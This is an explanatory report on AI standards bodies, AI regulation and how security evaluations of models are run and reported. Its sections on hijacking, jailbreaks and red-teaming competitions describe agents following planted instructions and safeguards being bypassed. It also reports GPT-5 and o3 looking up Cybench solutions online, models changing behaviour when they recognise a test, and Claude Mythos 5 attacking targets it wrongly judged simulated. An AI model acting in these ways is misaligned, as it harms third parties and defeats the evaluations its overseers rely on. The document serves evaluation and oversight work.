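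The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also publishes broader guidance. It wrote the latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with research institutes and companies taking part. The framework classifies risks and countermeasures, and has appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents. TC260 published the first version in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026, while JTC 21 was still working towards its first citation. This comparison somewhat overstates China's speed, since general guidance is much easier to revise than a standard that a laboratory can test against. But TC260, which works under a regulator, probably also has fewer parties to satisfy than JTC 21, which needs the approval of national bodies across Europe.

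### Who sits on the European committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot read the minutes or find out whom the experts represent. It wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

Membership matters because writing the standards requires judgments about rights as well as engineering. When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. For example, a standard on bias might affect how much more often a loan agent may refuse one group than another before its provider has to act. Engineers can measure that difference but have no special authority to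 decide how much of it is fair.

The European Commission disputed that industry dominates, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The public cannot easily check this figure, because the results are behind a login and the Commission says it holds no official statistics. The "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. A head count is also weak evidence of influence, since an expert whose employer pays for full-time standards work can draft far more than one who attends in spare hours.

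EU funding narrows the gap a little. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, though these sums cover all their standards work. Small Business Standards, also EU-funded, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

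The Commission makes a stronger case against Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal for rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. This objection doesn't apply to publishing experts' affiliations, which would exclude no one. The Commission replied that it doesn't have that information, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

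The law on access to those documents is unsettled. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on access to finished standards but not to minutes or lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so, which the Commission is free to decline.

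### Standards behind a paywall

*Is it really all about the money* explains that European standards bodies hold the copyright in harmonised standards and sell copies to finance their work. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse two non-profit groups access to four of these standards. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the groups' lawyers said the outcome would require "a full reset" of the system. The standards bodies read the ruling more narrowly, stressing in a statement in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the Court had not removed copyright, which may still limit what people do with the documents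 they obtain.

A later case about cigarettes shows both the value and the limits of access. An EU directive limits how much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide cigarettes may emit, and refers to ISO standards for how to measure them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to check whether filter cigarettes met the limits. The Rotterdam District Court found that the ISO method does not adequately account for smokers covering part of the filter, so laboratory results may understate what smokers inhale.

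The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises the judgment that followed on 21 April 2026. The Court held that access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU should bear the cost. But because the foundation had seen the ISO standards, it could not insist on a different method. A borrower who thinks a lender's security or bias test is too easy could end up in the same position. Free access to the standard would help the borrower find the weakness, but the committee would still decide whether to correct it.

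CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) again emphasised that copyright was untouched. Access is often limited. According to *The end of the "paywall" for standards?* from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, Germany's standards body DIN lets people read 446 harmonised standards online but charges for a licence to download or print them. In early 2026, 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards were harmonised, so about six in seven remain outside the 2024 ruling. DIN's publishing arm reports no financial damage yet. Slovenia goes further by using tax revenue to make harmonised standards free.

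The dispute also covers international standards, from which European AI standards borrow definitions. In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). They argued, among other things, that the Commission had not consulted them or separately assessed whether the public interest requires disclosing international standards.

For the AI Act, the right to free access to a harmonised standard depends on when the Official Journal cites it. The Commission accepts that a standard forms part of EU law once it is cited, as EN 18286 now has been, but not while it is a draft. The right therefore begins only after the committee has settled the text.

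### Four ways to make companies comply

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, studies seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It uses them to develop four models for protecting the most advanced AI systems against theft, misuse and compromise. The report has a narrower subject than the AI Act, but the choice between the models arises for other AI standards too.

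| Model | Who has to comply | Cost to industry | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | High | Strict rules hold back innovation or shut out small firms |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to supply federal agencies | Medium, depending on the sensitivity of the use | Developers stay away, or the government relaxes its rules to attract them |
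| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Low | Few join, or members agree on lenient rules |
| Supported self-regulation | Nobody | None imposed | Security varies from company to company |

Mitch and colleagues rate government enforcement highest for security and for the likelihood of compliance. In their plan, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that could inspect developers, attack their systems to test them and suspend their operations. The public would also have to pay for the inspectors. The plan would draw on NIST standards that do not yet exist. The EU's experience suggests that this is a serious weakness, because a regulator with all the legal powers it needs can still have to postpone enforcement if the standard isn't finished.

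Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies. A company that stops meeting the requirements can lose its authorisation and therefore its government customers. This threat works only on companies that need those customers. According to the RAND report, security requirements already deter some small firms from defence work, and a large AI developer with mostly private customers might likewise forgo government work.

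An industry scheme relies mainly on reputation. It can be more forceful when its members control something that others need. For example, a shop that ignores the payment card industry's security standard risks losing the ability to take card payments. AI developers have no similar power over one another. Still, they know their own systems well, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them.

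Under supported self-regulation, the government would share intelligence about threats and offer developers help with security testing and staff vetting. This imposes no burden on developers, but a developer that expects its rivals to spend little on security has a reason to do the same.

Regulators in the regimes that RAND studied rarely impose severe penalties. They usually give a company time to fix the problem, and save punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. A lenient regulator can still be effective, as long as companies believe it would act against those that refuse to improve.

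None of the four models describes the EU exactly, because the government there enforces requirements that a private committee writes. China's mandatory standards are closer to the first model. NIST's agent initiative fits the fourth, although the government could later require federal contractors to meet the resulting standards.

### The US proposals of November 2026

Two proposals from November 2026 would move the United States towards government enforcement. In one of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

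Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". RAND's findings give the charge some support, because rigid requirements can favour large companies that can afford to meet them. However, Amodei's plan is for frontier developers, and a high threshold for that category would exempt most small companies. If Congress sets the threshold low, the rules could protect Anthropic from competition.

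*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) focuses more on the missing standards, arguing that developers currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies create a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require specific safeguards. Independent examiners inside the companies would check these safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

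OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for binding security requirements, but would apply them to more organisations. Governments would require model developers, the companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. The bank would have its own security duties, even if it had bought its loan agent from a vendor.

The framework sets a six-month deadline for the hazard scale, which looks very optimistic given that the EU needed three years and five months for its first citation. Government agencies could probably move faster than JTC 21, since they would not need consensus among national standards bodies, and defining hazard levels takes less work than writing a full set of test methods. But examiners could not assign a model to a level without a reliable way to measure how much it would help an attacker.

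## What do security evaluations test, and what can their results show?

"Security evaluation" can mean either measuring how much a model would help an attacker or measuring how well a system resists attack. The bank's doctored payslips test resistance. They show whether an applicant can turn the loan agent against the bank, but not whether the model inside the agent could help someone break into a hospital's network. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a buyer who hears that a product "passed a security evaluation" should ask which kind.

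### Attacks on the system, and attacks with its help

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the danger.

| Danger | What a tester can do | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: instructions hidden in documents, emails or websites take over an agent | Plant instructions and count how often the agent follows them | Attacks the tester did not think of |
| Data poisoning: someone alters training data to change how the model behaves | Add marked examples to a copy of the data, see whether the developer's checks find them, and trace the data's origin | A fault that appears only with a trigger the tester does not know |
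| Theft of the model | Try to reach the model's files from outside and from an ordinary staff account | Insiders with wider access, and flaws that come to light later |
| Help with cyberattacks | Have the model exploit real software flaws or attack a simulated network | Performance against a network that someone is defending |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Put expert questions to the model, and compare people who have it with people who do not | Whether those people could finish the practical work |

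Jailbreaking belongs to both kinds, because the user attacks the model in order to harm somebody else. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. To judge the risk of misuse, an evaluator therefore needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards and how hard they are to bypass.

Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence of misuse risk. They measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with, say, an internet search. Researchers can use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the model may have made no difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points, the researchers would need about 290 people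 in each group.

Official guidance on such studies is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a first draft until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI.)

Testing the model alone on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is much cheaper. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale made with NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI), to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. A high score on such a benchmark does not establish uplift, since people might find the same answers in a library.

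### From objective to debugging

AI institutes from nine countries and the EU have agreed on a procedure for running benchmarks, which they completed in July 2026 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented that guide as an initial draft in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The network still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

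The network mainly covers tests of capability that other people have already built. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers actively look for ways to break a system, as well as uplift studies and the interpretation of results. NIST's draft does have a part on analysing and reporting results. Neither document is a full guide to testing the loan agent, but most of the steps carry over. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will give particular attention to agents next. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

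Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the model inside the loan agent could help a criminal break into computers. The evaluator first writes down the objective, because comparing two models may require different tests from deciding whether one is dangerous. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to work out which results would change a decision.

The evaluator then defines the construct, which is the specific ability the test will measure. "Hacking" is too broad, but "turning a known browser flaw into a program that takes control of the computer" is narrow enough to show that the test excludes finding new flaws and hiding from defenders. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. Otherwise, a model that triggers the flaw but cannot take control scores zero, the same as a model that makes no progress.

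The network recommends that evaluators choosing a test inspect individual tasks where possible and check how hard they are. If every leading model scores 95 per cent, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Human results also help evaluators interpret scores, because 10 per cent could be poor or remarkable depending on how experts do.

An evaluation protocol sets out which tasks to use, how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers. Evaluators should grade all models the same way, but the prompts may need to differ because one that works well for one model can lower another's score. To measure the most each model can do, evaluators have to find a good prompt for each.

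That search is part of elicitation, the prompting, tools and tuning used to bring out what a model can do. If an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. The network therefore suggests splitting the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80 per cent for tuning, and 20–30 per cent held back for the final score.

On a small benchmark, this precaution makes the final score much less precise. A set of 41 tasks would leave about ten for the final score. If the model solved five of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from 19 to 81 per cent. If it solved 20 of all 41, the interval would run from 33 to 65 per cent. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

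A program can grade tasks that have a checkable result, such as control of a target computer. For free text, evaluators often use another language model, and should check a sample of its grades against human grades. They also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. A model that solves a task once in five tries scores 20 per cent on average but 100 per cent if any success counts, and the second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment on the NIST draft, argues that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right, alongside accuracy.

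Evaluators debug throughout the test, beginning with small runs and reading transcripts, especially of failures, because a score of zero may come from a formatting error, a refusal or a badly configured copy of the model. High scores also need checking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 looked up a solution online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. CAISI suggests closing such loopholes and putting clear rules in the prompt.

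### Two government evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models, using 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results for both resistance to attack and capability. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. The best US model solved over 20 per cent more cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

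The jailbreak result is more useful to a buyer than the hijacking result because it includes both rates. The hijacking figure, "twelve times more likely", could mean 6 per cent against 0.5 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent. The announcement is also partly political. The US commerce secretary declares in it that "American AI dominates", and CAISI was acting on a White House plan that required it to evaluate Chinese models. The numbers may well be right, but it would help if someone outside the US government repeated the tests. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures don't show how current products would perform.

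CAISI and UK AISI tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July 2026. They published their first results a week after its release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the risk that the model could help with cyberattacks.

One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets, from causing a crash to running any code an attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never reached that final stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

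In the other test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

That one success is stronger evidence than the nine failures because it shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it initial access. Its reliability is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Similarly, no successes in 41 tasks would rule out only rates above about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the tasks were a random sample of browser flaws.

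The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a path for the attack.

### How a 1 per cent failure rate adds up

Resistance tests often report the share of attacks that succeed, and a low share sounds safe. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

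1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634, or about 63 per cent. The attacker's chance is about 10 per cent with ten attempts and about 95 per cent with 300, which is the 299-payslip calculation from the attacker's side. A loan agent that only just misses the 1 per cent limit will usually withstand a single doctored payslip, but a fraudster who can submit a hundred will probably get a loan. The bank can reduce this risk without changing the model, for instance by limiting the number of applications per person.

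CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. The centre used AgentDojo, a public test in which agents encounter planted instructions while carrying out everyday tasks, such as banking or booking travel. The agents ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25.

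If attempts were independent and every attack had a 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Even an attack with a 10 per cent chance on each attempt would have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The 80 per cent figure therefore suggests that some attacks hardly ever worked, even when CAISI repeated them.

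The loan agent's 1 per cent limit is also an average. If success rates vary as much among the attacks behind it, a fraudster who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has less than a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A fraudster who tries 100 different attacks is certain to succeed if any of them always works.

Averages can also hide differences in how much damage attacks would cause. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI considered downloading and running a malicious script a particularly serious risk because it succeeded often and could enable many other attacks.

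### Attackers who study the system

A fixed set of test attacks does not change when an attack fails, as real attackers' methods do. Developers can even train their models against a published set, which may lower the attacks' success rate without making the system harder to fool in other ways.

CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. Against this model, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so a fraudster might not need to know much about a bank's agent to hijack it.

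CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public competition that used the same approach on a larger scale. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. With so many attempts, this was almost inevitable. If the attempts had been independent and spread evenly across the models, a model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hijacked on each attempt would still have had about a 98 per cent chance of being hijacked at least once.

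The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A test set made up only of attacks that worked on weak models could therefore make a robust model look safer than it is, so evaluators should include attacks that have beaten the most robust models available.

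When testers can eventually break every system, the effort they need can be a better measure of security than their success rate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is progress, but the time needed depends on the testers' skill, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it in seconds.

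### What a score leaves out

A low score on a misuse test is reassuring, but it can result from poor testing. The model may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time to reason. A low score therefore shows only the minimum that the model can do under the test's conditions. The Kimi K3 evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests because of how they had to host the model, and they limited each attempt on the simulated network to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. They might have found greater capability with more tests or a higher limit.

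Contamination can instead raise scores, because a model trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers may do better on them than on new ones. ExploitBench is public and uses flaws from after 2023, so the training data of models released in 2026 may include descriptions of those flaws. Private tasks reduce the problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

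The tested version of a model may also differ from the one people use. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators turned off system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The US results therefore show what someone could do after stealing such a model or bypassing its safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone with an open-weight model's files can modify it. The US models are more capable, but the difference in practical danger may be smaller than the difference in scores.

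TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models it tested from local copies of their weights instead of using the vendors' services. This can only be true of the open-weight models, since GPT-5's weights are not public. If a service built on DeepSeek adds its own filters, its users may get fewer harmful answers than CAISI did.

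Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written separate advice for evaluators testing a complete system, such as the loan agent. It includes how to build realistic test environments.

### Models that suspect a test

Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, but it does not necessarily do so.

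*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal activity for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. This gap is serious because, if awareness made the model more careful, it will behave worse in use than in the test. Awareness could also make a model less careful, because it treats the victims as imaginary.

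There is some evidence of the second pattern in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during UK AISI's own cyber tests. In simulated replications of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, but the paper recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

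The network asks evaluators to report when a model expresses awareness of being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The bank's evaluator could make the test more realistic by using payslips and account records that closely resemble those of real applicants. After release, the bank could also mix test payslips into ordinary applications, with a safeguard to stop any money being paid out, and compare the failure rate with the laboratory rate.

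## What must an evaluation report disclose for outsiders to judge it?

Suppose the vendor of the loan agent tells the bank that none of 299 doctored payslips fooled the agent. This may be true and still be weak evidence that the agent is secure. The vendor may have written only ten distinct attacks and made the other 289 by changing the names. It may have reported the fourteenth run of the test after the agent failed the first thirteen, or tested the agent with a filter that the bank's version lacks. The vendor knows how it ran the test and could explain this in a page or two.

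Developers of the most capable models usually publish a model report, also called a model card or system card, with a major release to describe how they tested the model and what they found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should contain, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Version 1 covers only benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its designers expect it to be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

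### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three criteria apply only to tests with human graders and three only to tests with automated ones, and a developer either describes its human baseline (three criteria) or explains why it has none (two). Assessors award one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The information has to be in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

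The criteria on threat relevance require the developer to describe the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would make the model dangerous. In STREAM's example, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, who find laboratory technique a major barrier. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant because a model that gives PhD-level advice might lower that barrier. The developer must also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. It must include at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out.

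The developer should disclose how many questions the test had, what form the answers took, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded free-text answers, the developer should describe their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they disagreed. If another model graded the answers, the developer should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with human ones, because automated graders can favour answers from models of their own family.

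Three criteria on elicitation cover the version tested, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing budget. A developer that only lists its methods earns half a point. For full credit, it must describe them in detail, including how it designed the prompts.

The performance criteria require the developer to report suitable summary figures, such as the mean and maximum score, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The developer must also report any tests under different conditions. STREAM's invented model, Apex 2.7, scores 47.3 per cent on average under standard conditions and 52.6 per cent with additional supporting software. With more computing resources as well, and counting only the best of five answers, it scores 63.7 per cent.

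These scores mean little without a baseline. In the example, 15 human experts average 62 per cent, so the model looks weaker than an expert in the first test and about as good in the last. The last score somewhat overstates what an attacker could get from the model, because without the answer key they would not always know which of five answers was best. The developer has to describe the experts' fields, how it recruited and motivated them, and how long they had. Rushed or bored experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

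Finally, the interpretation criteria cover how a developer gets from scores to a decision, and a developer can meet them once for the whole report. They require the developer to state its conclusion about the risk and which results would have changed that conclusion. The developer must also predict how much the model might improve over the next few months, describe any notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results, and state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which for some teams has been only hours or days.

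### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and Righetti work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The three researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. The reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it.

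For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and otherwise by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other people might score some criteria differently.

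For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports earned partial or full credit, and for eight, at least one earned full credit. These figures take the best result on each criterion across all three reports, and individual tests did much worse. One test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while another met eight of 22. The best test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19.

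Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model.

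None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The Opus 4 report, for instance, describes the 33 questions in a private biological weapons test only in general terms, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. With so few questions, the scores are also imprecise. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not state how the results together would change its view of the risk.

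### One virology test in two formats

According to OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent.

OpenAI had used questions that asked the model to choose a single answer, while SecureBio recommends asking it to identify every correct option. With five options, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right in the single-answer format, but only a one in 31 chance if any combination of one or more options could be correct.

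Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have stopped distinguishing between the two models. That would be odd at 59 per cent, unless many of the remaining questions were faulty or ambiguous in that format. The later version of the test also had slightly different questions, which may explain part of the change.

OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. However, OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the scores. If it had also left out the format, readers would have had no sign that the test might miss an improvement in a dangerous ability.

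The number of questions matters here as well. If each model answers *n* questions once and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between 44 and 35 per cent is

√[(0.44 × 0.56 + 0.35 × 0.65) / *n*]

The nine-point gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it is at least 1.96 times this figure, which requires 225 questions. Fewer may be enough in practice because both models answer the same questions. Readers cannot do this calculation without knowing *n*.

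### Reports in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of model reports from 2026. The closest evidence is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. At least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, could not be determined for 93.9 per cent.

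Developers' own results were the least complete. In the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported results, the independent evaluators disclosed an average of 16.6 per cent of the settings and the developers disclosed none.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Reuel and colleagues drew on a shared database, leaderboards and community contributions, and may have missed settings that a developer explains deep in a long system card. Still, missing settings leave real disagreements unexplained. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 had scores that differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold.

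Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. In July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed that category. The three leaders did better on information sharing, with grades from B− to B+, but that category also covers areas like voluntary pledges and lobbying. The index suggests that the companies in the 2025 comparison are still ahead of most others, but it provides little evidence on whether their reports have become more detailed.

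### Publishing results and filing them

The law uses both published results and filings with an authority. Anyone, including rivals and journalists, can look for mistakes in results that a company publishes. A company can include secrets in what it files, but the public then has to trust the authority to read the filing carefully.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or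 seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

These developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may not learn what a company found about a model before its release. Internal use can begin well before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

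New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending text in New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law on what developers must publish. Summaries of internal risks go every three months to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any change in that schedule. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement", but it only has to cover their names, addresses, owners and contacts.

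California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

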